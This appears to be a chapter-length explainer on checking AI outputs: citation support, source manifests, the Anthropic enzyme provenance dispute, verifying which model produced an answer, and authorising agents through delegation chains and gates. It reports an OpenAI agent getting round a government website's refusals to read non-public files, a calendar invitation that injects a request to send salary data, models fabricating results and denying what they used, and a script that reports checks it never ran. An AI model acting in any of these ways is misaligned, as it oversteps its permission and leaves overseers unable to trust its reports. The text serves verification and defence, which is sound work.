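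Some rules for lawyers have a similar gap. One US state now requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). A lawyer could take "accurately cited" to mean only that the name and page number are right.

### Whether the source supports the statement

To check whether a source supports an output, a person or a model takes one statement at a time, reads the source, and decides whether someone who accepted the source would have to accept the statement. Researchers call this relation entailment. Suppose the letter says the tenant now earns 1,450 euros a month, and the tax record shows an income of 17,400 euros for last year. The record doesn't support the statement, because it doesn't show what the tenant earns now. A checker that only compared numbers might still pass it, since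 17,400 divided by twelve is 1,450.

Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of check for medicine in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits a model's answer into statements, fetches the sources it cites, and has a language model judge whether those sources support each statement. They ran it on seven models with 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support.

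GPT-4o with web search was among the better performers. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These two figures are informative together. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

of the time. The real share was about half, so the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer should therefore trust the others in it less.

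An unsupported medical statement may still be true, because the model may have learned it elsewhere. Some of the apparent failures may also be the checker's mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, the checker, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of such judgements.

Legal research tools that search a database before they answer had similar trouble. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose figures UNC Law Library cites, found hallucination rates of 17–33%. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it. Most readers of these rates would therefore overestimate how many cases the tools invented.

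Both audits tested models from around 2024. Current models may well do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in research up to June 2026, found that models do best on structured tasks where they can retrieve sources and someone can check the result, but that even frontier models fabricated results under pressure.

Programs that check references can also look more thorough than they are. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude read 164 pages of legal briefs and turn them into a graph of 40 arguments, with 92 links showing which arguments attack or support which. Claude then wrote a script to verify the graph. The script confirms that every link leads to an argument in the file, but not that one argument really attacks the other. In the version printed in the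 paper, the part meant to check the order of the briefs prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any dates. The paper includes Claude's warning that checking legal accuracy requires an expert.

### Whether the system used the source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can still answer from memory and then cite whichever document fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They distinguish correct citations, where the document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the model relied on the document. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

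A post-rationalised citation misleads readers even when the document supports the statement, though this may not matter much for a single true sentence. Readers who see a citation assume that the answer would have been different if the source had been different, which is false in this case. If the tax office corrects its record next month, an agent that relies on the application form will keep citing the record for the old figure.

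Asking a model what it based an output on is not a reliable check. Bowers and Ludäscher cite research in which models denied relying on information they had demonstrably used. A retrieval log, kept by the software around the model, is better evidence. If the log shows no request for the tax record, the agent didn't read it in that session. If the log does show a request, the agent had the record but may have ignored it.

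To find out whether a source made a difference, a tester can remove it and run the system again. Models vary from run to run, so this takes many runs with the source and many without. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source present}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source removed}).$$

If the letter gives 1,450 euros in all 20 runs with the tax record but in only 2 of 20 without it, $\Delta$ is about 0.9 and the record mattered. If the figure appears every time in both sets, $\Delta$ is about zero, but that doesn't prove the agent ignored the record. The application form contains the same figure, so removing either document alone changes nothing, even if the agent compared the two.

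Changing the source avoids this problem. The tester puts 1,540 euros in a copy of the tax record, leaves the form unchanged, and checks which figure appears in the letter. If it is 1,540, the agent took it from the record. If it is still 1,450, the agent may have used only the form, or it may have detected the conflict and used the form's figure. The log might help to show which. All these tests use new runs, so they show how the system tends to behave. For the letter the tenant received, the main evidence is still the log from that day.

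Neither approach works well for what a model learned in training. No log shows which training document influenced a sentence, and removing a document would mean retraining the model without it.

### Whether the system was entitled to use it

To check entitlement, the verifier compares the use of a source with a document that permits it, such as a database licence, a contract with a publisher, or the tenant's consent to a query at the tax office. The document must cover that source and purpose, and must have been in force on the day of use. A licence that lets caseworkers read a rent database may not let an agent copy entries into letters. Withdrawing consent in June doesn't make a query in March improper, but a verifier who looks only at the tenant's current settings would think it was.

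A program can do much of this if somebody has stored the permissions as structured records, like the consent events in the data protection monitor described earlier. Being able to open a source is little evidence of permission to use it, since many web pages are free to read but have terms that forbid commercial copying. Sometimes a court has to decide whether such terms bind an AI developer or whether a copyright exception overrides them, and until it does, the verdict should be "undetermined".

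### Signed source manifests

All four checks are easier if the system records its sources when it produces the output. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes a retrieval system that attaches a signed receipt to each important answer. The receipt ties the answer to hashes of the sources it cites, and the system withholds an answer if its evidence doesn't meet set thresholds. The paper is a design study, and nobody has deployed or validated the system, so its figures, such as a cut of at least 20% in confident errors, are targets.

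A manifest for the tenant's letter might list the tax record and the application form, with a hash of each file, the time the agent retrieved it, the passage the agent relied on, and the consent that covered the query. The office would add a hash of the letter and sign the whole list.

A hash lets an auditor check that an archived source is byte for byte the file that the agent retrieved. If the file's hash still matches the value in the manifest a year later, nobody has swapped in a version that fits the letter better. This assumes that the office couldn't rewrite the manifest too, so the manifest needs an outside time-stamp or a copy that somebody else holds. The office must also keep the file, because a hash can't restore it. Keeping the file is especially important for web pages, since a new advertisement changes the hash even if the article is the same.

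A hash doesn't show whether the source is true or whether the letter follows from it. It can also leak information. Someone who has only the hash of a monthly income can hash every plausible figure until one matches, so the office should add a secret random string to the figure before hashing it.

If there are many sources, the office can combine their hashes in a tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left, which it signs. To prove later that one document was on a list of a million, it has to reveal only about 20 hashes. Le Ray's glossary also describes a variant, the sparse Merkle tree, in which every possible hash has its own fixed place. An empty place proves that a file with that hash was not on the list.

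Proof of absence is attractive when someone suspects that a system used a source it didn't cite, but it rules out only exact copies. If the system stored the same document with one extra space, the hash would be different, and the system could still prove that the original was absent.

### The enzyme dispute

Citation checks start with a source that the output names. In September 2026, a dispute arose over a source that an output might have left out.

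According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, Claude agents found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), and selected 20 for closer study (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The repeats resembled those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used in modern gene editing. Anthropic called the new system ART. It acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed the repeats and the second protein as new (The Indian Express' *Anthropic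 says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had found the repeats and the protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group hadn't published this, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the system. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

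None of this affects whether the finding is correct. Other biologists can examine the DNA sequences. Anthropic's team saw in data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that the repeats produce many short RNA molecules, and it got the same result after putting the repeats into *E. coli* (Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*). So the claim that the repeats exist and produce RNA has good support, but the system's function is undetermined. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses those RNAs, or that the system can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

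Bowers and Ludäscher describe the principle involved: how someone found a result is one matter, and how others can justify it is another. In their example, Claude produces a certificate that the number $N = 474{,}397{,}531$ is prime. It consists of the factorisation $N-1 = 2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 251^3$ and a number $a$ such that

$$a^{N-1} \equiv 1 \pmod N, \qquad a^{(N-1)/p} \not\equiv 1 \pmod N \ \text{ for } p = 2, 3, 5, 251.$$

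Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic, and it would be just as valid if Claude had copied it from somebody's notebook.

Outside mathematics, a result's correctness is harder to separate from its origin, because origin affects how much agreement between findings counts as evidence. Anthropic and Mestre's group both found the repeats, but their findings support each other only if neither came from the other.

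In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work. He sees two possible explanations. Information from his group may have reached the model through training, or the scientists may have contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests, which he thinks is more plausible. He also found it striking that both groups analysed the same 2022 dataset. How much that overlap matters depends on how many suitable datasets existed. If this was the only good record of RNA from such an infection, any competent team would have used it.

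Dated drafts, messages and the 2023 patent filing that lists Mestre as a co-inventor can show what his group knew and when. Reporters have reviewed some of this material, and a bioengineer in San Francisco says that Mestre had been discussing these systems with his team for years. The Copenhagen group therefore probably knew of the system first, but it would take different records to settle whether Anthropic's result came from theirs.

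The quickest way to check the training explanation is to compare dates. If Anthropic had fixed the model's training data before Mestre uploaded his analysis of the repeats, the model can't have learned it from him. If the upload came first, an auditor would have to search the training data for his chats and for distinctive content, such as "jumbotrons", his group's nickname for the enzymes. Searching for the exact files wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that a hash proof wouldn't. His account settings would help determine whether any such use was permitted, because in 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats if users allowed it. Even permitted use could make "on its own" misleading.

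Checking the other explanation requires the agents' instructions and logs. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes, but have not published the exact prompts. If the examples were close relatives of the enzymes in question, or if a prompt mentioned repeats near the gene, the scientists did more of the work than the announcement implies. If the instructions were general and the log shows an agent finding the repeats while it looked through neighbouring DNA, Anthropic's account becomes much more credible.

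Someone could also repeat the search with a model whose training data predates Mestre's uploads. If that model found the repeats from the same instructions, the discovery did not require his material, though the material might still have helped the original agents. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be worse at biology. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concluded in October that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used the unpublished work. That is correct, but nobody outside the company has been able to examine the records that would contain such evidence, so the origin of the finding remains undetermined.

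## Checking which model produced an output

Repeating the enzyme search with an older model could help settle that dispute, but only if the older model really produced the new results. Customers and regulators usually have to trust the provider about this because they see only the output text. A watermark can show that one of the provider's models was probably involved, but not what instructions and inputs it had. Inference means running a trained model, and inference verification means checking whether a particular model, given particular instructions and inputs, produced a particular output.

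Checking which model produced an output matters most when somebody has approved only one version of a model. Suppose a city tested a model on 2,000 old applications for housing benefit and approved only that version. If the provider answers some requests with a cheaper model, the test provides no evidence about the letters that model writes. Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* makes the same point about loan approvals, which should come from the model tested for that purpose.

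*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money unnoticed. The provider can use a smaller model when demand is high, store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, cut off part of a long input, or reuse an answer to a similar request. Honest providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

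Four methods can check the provider's claim:

| Method | What the verifier needs | What a pass supports | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with the same seed | The weights, the full input, the settings and the seed | The stated model and settings produced this batch of text | Its own copy of the model |
| Statistical test | The weights and a few hundred answers | The service mostly uses the stated model | That the provider treats test requests like all others |
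| Attestation | A statement signed by the chip | The stated software and weights produced this answer | The maker of the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, and a proof | The committed weights give this answer | Standard assumptions of cryptography |

### Re-running with the same seed

The obvious check is to run the model again on the same input and compare the texts, but this can fail even if the provider is honest. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Once a single token differs, the rest of the text may too. In one study cited by Karvonen and colleagues, researchers gave a Qwen model the same input 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

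Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by not generating a second text. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number from which software produces its "random" choices. The provider writes its answer with that seed. The verifier then feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model in one pass. At each position, this gives a score $\ell_i$ for every possible next token $i$, based on the tokens that the provider actually wrote. The verifier adds the random noise $g_i$ that the seed produces, scaled by the temperature $T$ (the setting for how random the choice is):

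$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The verifier would have chosen the token with the highest $z_i$. If the provider chose the same token, the position scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the difference between the two tokens' values of $z$. Rounding mostly swaps tokens that were nearly tied, so an honest provider's mismatches tend to have small scores. An early mismatch doesn't cause later ones, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text.

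More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. But a model with a minor fault often matches on more than 95%, so the verifier has to average the scores over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B stored at 4 bits per weight from the usual 16-bit version almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the same model, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 if honest providers used different types of chip. A single benefits letter might therefore be long enough to detect a heavily compressed model, but detecting smaller changes would take a batch of letters.

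This method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the verifier's single pass takes less time than generating the text did. The main obstacle is that the verifier needs the model's weights. A customer can check an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a company can check its own servers. A customer of a closed model needs someone with access to the weights to run the check for them.

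If a provider won't share seeds, the verifier can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two behaved about as advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt format and older hidden instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that something in the setup differs, but doesn't identify what. A dishonest provider could also evade this check by running the right model only for requests with a temperature of zero.

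### Testing a service against a reference model

Without a seed, a tester can still compare a service's answers with what the stated model tends to write. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this using a reference copy of the model that the tester runs. As Karvonen and colleagues describe the test, the tester gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference copy for each prompt. The tester then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely its words are. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally common.

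Such tests lose power when the provider substitutes another model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that when 20% of the answers came from a substitute, a standard test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

It helps to work out how many answers a perfect test would need. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, at random, and the tester can always tell which model wrote an answer. The probability that $n$ answers all come from the right model is $0.95^n$. To catch the provider with 95% probability, the tester needs

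$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so 59 answers are enough. If the provider substituted the cheaper model in only 1% of requests, it would take 299. A clean sample of 59 still leaves open that almost 5% of the provider's other answers come from the cheaper model, so it can't establish which model wrote one particular tenant's letter.

Real tests miss some substituted answers and wrongly flag some genuine ones. If a test misses half the substituted answers, the tester needs 119 answers instead of 59. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, about 45% of honest providers would have at least one flagged answer among 59. A tester therefore has to wait for several flagged answers before accusing a provider, which requires a larger sample.

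Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measured how well this works on real services. They run the stated model on each answer to see how improbable its words are. Let $s_t$ be the negative logarithm of the probability of the token at position $t$, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the stated model had chosen the token. The score of an answer is

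$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them. These choices tend to shift the scores of all answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model makes a few answers stand out. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero on average, then count the answers that still score above 3. They set the alarm threshold by simulating honest configurations. When they left repetition penalties out of the simulation, they wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

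With the full set of configurations, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. But when a provider substituted another model in 5% of 200 requests, the chance of detection ranged from 0% to 96%, depending mainly on the substitute. In tests of Qwen3.8-27B that imitated ordinary use, the alarm required at least six outlying answers. At that rate of substitution, a provider supplies ten substituted answers on average, so more than half of them have to be outliers. The test caught the provider 94% of the time when the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It almost never detected the previous Qwen release, taken from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This weakness matters to the housing office because a provider might well replace an approved version with the one just before or after it.

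An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 US cents in fees and uses two to eight minutes of graphics processor (GPU) time. Like re-running, it requires the weights of the stated model. It also works only if the provider can't recognise the test requests, so the office would do best to mix them with its normal traffic.

### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that uses one to verify answers:

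1. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip records hashes of that software and of its own firmware.
2. The provider loads the model in encrypted form, and the enclave decrypts it and hashes the weights.
3. The user sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave runs the model and returns the answer with a statement that links the hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer.
4. The chip signs the statement with a key that nobody can extract. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the published ones.

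The user never needs the weights, so this also works for closed models. Each answer also has its own evidence. However, the statement covers only what the enclave hashed. If the provider adds hidden instructions in some other way, the statement could be valid for a prompt the user never saw in full.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the uncompressed model on a GPU. (The factor of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with an unprotected processor.) Most of the extra cost came from doing without a GPU, since on the same number of processor cores the model produced 1.84 tokens per second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside it. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's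 H100, but they didn't measure it. At the time, such an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, for example by observing side effects of a computation such as its timing. A housing office can probably accept this risk, since a cloud company that broke into an enclave would risk a great deal to save a provider a few cents per letter. Two rival states checking each other's AI systems can't rely on that deterrent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted chip suppliers, and says some existing chips may have to be replaced. As an alternative, it considers a separate device, inspected by both sides, that intercepts the data passing between chips and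 compares it with the declared use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, users don't have to trust the hardware either. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that running those weights on the prompt produces that answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

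Such proofs are possible because a computation can be easier to check than to repeat. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check whether $C$ is really the product of $A$ and $B$, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

To check a claim that $C = AB$ for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying $A$ by $B$, and if any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides differ for almost every $r$. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole computation. The provider commits to the intermediate values before it learns the random numbers, so it can't adjust the values to pass the test.

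The proof's equations have to hold exactly, which is a problem for models whose results depend on rounding. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. The provider must serve this version to its customers, or the proof would be about a different computation. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the usual 16-bit model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two related Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An approval based on tests of the original would still have to be extended to the new version.

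Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove the 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A proof for a sequence of this length costs about 6.4 cents, takes up 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues cite a system from 2024 that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

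The largest model in these comparisons is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system can prove Maverick's inference while keeping the weights hidden, and each request produces a proof of about 18.8 MB. It handles passages of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same input. Solberg uses a different baseline, so the two overheads aren't directly comparable.

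A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices and the point where the reply stops. A FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and a reply that the provider cuts short can pass as complete. A benefits letter, for example, might be missing its final paragraph on how to appeal.

Song's own design leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and proves only a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The largest model for which a complete proof of this kind has been timed has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds. The paper is a single-author preprint and does not yet give the full argument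 that the faster version keeps the weights secret.

Every proof of this kind also depends on a commitment to the right model. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the city would have to obtain the commitment when it tests the model, with evidence that the commitment matches the weights being tested. Otherwise, the provider could commit to the cheaper model from the start and produce valid proofs for every letter.

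### From the right model to a good answer

Proof that the approved model produced an answer is not evidence that the answer is true, safe or permitted. If the approved model misread the tenant's rent, all four methods would still pass the letter, and re-running the model would most likely produce the same mistake. None of the methods would detect a forged payslip, a letter that puts the tenant in danger, or the missing committee vote. Proofs about permissions exist, but they are separate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore sets one goal for checking whether a model's outputs were generated as claimed and another for checking whether the model has the required properties.

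Inference verification can connect an answer to tests of the model that produced it. In *Attestable Audits*, the provider loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. Neither can see the other's material, so the provider can't train its model on the questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, the answer comes with a statement that includes this score.

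Schnabl and colleagues tried this with 500 prompts from each of three tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right. A user with an attested answer to such a question would know for certain that it came from this model, which gets about half of these questions wrong. On ToxicChat, a test with provocative prompts, 2.4% of the model's outputs were toxic. Each score is an average over its test, so the housing office would need a test made up of benefit applications to learn much about the model's reliability on its letters.

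An audit of the compressed model may not show how well the full model performs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that it can stand in for an audit of the full model, since the enclave can certify that the small model was made from the full one. But the full model scored 58.9% on MMLU, 7.5 points more than the compressed one, although it also accepted longer inputs. If the two can differ this much, the office should rely only on a score for the exact weights that write its letters.

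Even a signed score can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests also applies to signed scores.

Any change to the weights, even a harmless correction, changes the hash, so the old score no longer applies. If the provider updates its model every month, the city has to repeat the audit every month or keep using the old version.

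## Checking authorisation: who permitted the action

An approved model running on the right input can still do something that nobody allowed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files behind an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. The website refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the restrictions, read both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

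The government says the agent accessed no individual medical data, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Both findings are provisional because the investigation continues. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had not detected it.

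The agent was technically able to open the files, but it had no permission. Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, which here meant the Australian government, and the website had already denied access. OpenAI, the agent's principal, couldn't have authorised the access because the files weren't OpenAI's. OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. Checking only whether the server had delivered the files would not have shown a verifier whether the agent had permission.

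### A chain of permissions

Permission often passes through several people or agents before it reaches the agent that acts. Suppose a manager at the housing office may approve up to 5,000 euros per tenant for moving costs. She lets the office's AI agent spend up to 500 euros on one tenant's move, and that agent lets a sub-agent, a second AI agent that books vans, spend up to 100 euros. Passing on permission like this is called delegation. Each grant has a scope, which is what the holder may do, and an expiry date, and whoever gave the grant can revoke it early.

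| Holder | Limit | Purpose | Valid until | Who signs the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5,000 euros per tenant | One-off payments | 31 December | The city's finance office |
| Agent | 500 euros | This tenant's moving costs | 30 April | The manager |
| Sub-agent | 100 euros | Van hire for this tenant | 25 April | The agent |

On 24 April, the sub-agent asks the payment system to pay a van hire firm 45 euros. The system starts with the signatures. It knows the finance office's public key. The finance office's grant contains the manager's public key, her grant contains the agent's, and the agent's grant contains the sub-agent's. The system can therefore verify all three grants and the sub-agent's signature on the request. (Whether the city could rightfully give the manager this power is a question of legitimacy, which no signature settles.)

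The system then checks that no grant is wider than the one above it. The limits fall from 5,000 to 500 to 100 euros, van hire is a moving cost, and no grant outlasts the one it came from. If the agent had written 800 euros into the sub-agent's grant, its signature would be valid, but it would be giving away money it didn't have. The system could reject that grant or apply the lowest limit in the chain:

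$$\min(5000,\ 500,\ 800) = 500.$$

Every grant must also be in force. None has expired by 24 April, but the manager may have revoked one. If she cancelled the agent's grant on 23 April because the tenant's brother had offered his van, the sub-agent's grant ends too, even though its own expiry date is 25 April.

Finally, the permission has to apply to this request. The sub-agent's signature covers the firm, the amount, the booking and a number it uses only once. Without that number, the firm could submit the same request twice and receive 90 euros, which is still within the limit.

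The office can still overspend when all these checks pass. The agent could create six sub-agents and grant each 100 euros. Each grant is narrower than the agent's own 500-euro grant, but together they allow 600 euros. The payment system therefore has to add up all spending under the agent's grant, including by sub-agents, and refuse any payment that would take the total above 500 euros.

Some tokens make it impossible for a holder to remove a limit. One kind is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. The payment system has a secret key $k$ and uses a keyed hash function $H$, whose result nobody can compute without the key. Each result becomes the key for the next condition:

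$$t_0 = H_k(\text{manager's grant}), \quad t_1 = H_{t_0}(\text{at most 500 euros}), \quad t_2 = H_{t_1}(\text{at most 100 euros}).$$

The sub-agent receives $t_2$ and the text of all the conditions. The payment system recomputes $t_2$ from $k$ and enforces every condition. The sub-agent can add conditions, but to remove the last one it received, it would need $t_1$, which nobody can feasibly compute from $t_2$. However, the agent has $t_1$ and could hand that over instead, giving the sub-agent access to the whole 500 euros, so somebody still has to make sure that the agent narrows the grant.

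### Ending a permission

An expiry date is a poor substitute for ending a grant when it is no longer needed. If the tenant cancels her move on 22 April, the sub-agent's grant remains valid for three more days. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for revoking access early. A user gives an agent access to a database for an hour and revokes it after 45 minutes. A query in minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has stored its credentials. The test also covers a query that is already running when the user revokes access.

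A system can verify tokens like macaroons without contacting anyone else, which is one of their main attractions. But revoking them quickly requires an online check again, as Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. A payment system that can't reach the manager's list of revoked grants must either refuse valid payments or risk making cancelled ones.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that checks for revocation before every action, so an agent whose permission is revoked has to stop at its next step. This delays each request slightly, and the agent can't act while the checking service is down. For payments, these drawbacks seem acceptable, because the office can send money a day late more easily than it can recover it.

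### Why the gate sits outside the model

The payment system acts as a gate, blocking any payment it hasn't approved. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model should only propose actions, while separate software decides whether to allow them. Writing "Spend no more than 100 euros on van hire" into the sub-agent's instructions would be simpler, but training can only make a model less likely to propose forbidden actions, not guarantee that it never will. Training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, so an agent may exceed its permissions in pursuing its task. In the Medicare case, OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers.

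Agents also read text written by strangers. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant follows it and tries to open the personnel database, then to send an email. A gate refuses both actions because the user granted permission only to read that week's calendar, so the gate doesn't have to recognise the sentence as an attack. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where an attacker gets a program to use authority that someone else gave it.

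Where the gate sits affects what it can decide. Software that coordinates the agent can record that the request to send salary details came from an invitation, but another program may be able to reach the mail server without going through that software. A gate at the mail server covers every message, but it may receive only a valid credential and an outside address, and then it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

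A gate inside the agent's own program offers less protection than an external one. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an internal gate can fail together with the agent, and that the same team changes both under the same deadlines. They work for Aurite AI, which builds external gates, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But security engineers have recommended since the 1970s that a separate component check every access.

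### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorising agents, numbered R1 to R7. They propose the list for others to criticise and don't claim it is complete. The table applies each requirement to the housing office and gives their view of how far it can be stated and checked formally.

| Requirement | At the housing office | Can it be formalised? |
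|---|---|---|
| R1: attributability | The payment system can trace each request to the manager through verified grants | Largely |
| R2: explicit delegation | Each grant states what the holder may do, for whom and for how long | Partly: a program can check the fields, but not whether they express what the manager meant |
| R3: narrowing at each hop | No grant is wider than the one above it | Largely |
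| R4: limits on combining information | The agent can't piece together facts that its task doesn't require | This is the hardest |
| R5: validity in time | Permission ends when the move is over or the manager cancels it | Partly: a program can check dates, but not always whether the task is over |
| R6: enforcement at the moment of action | No payment goes around the gate | Largely: a program can search a simplified model of the system for a way around it |
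| R7: tamper-resistant records | The manager can later reconstruct who paid whom, and on what authority | Largely |

R4 is harder than limiting the six sub-agents' spending because information can't be added up the way money can. Suppose one tool shows the agent the tenant's new address, another shows that she asked for letters to go elsewhere, and a third shows that her partner isn't on the new lease. Each tool has a legitimate use, but anyone who combines these three facts can guess that she is leaving him. Software can track which sources went into an output, but not everything a reader could infer from it. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such combinations to what a task requires.

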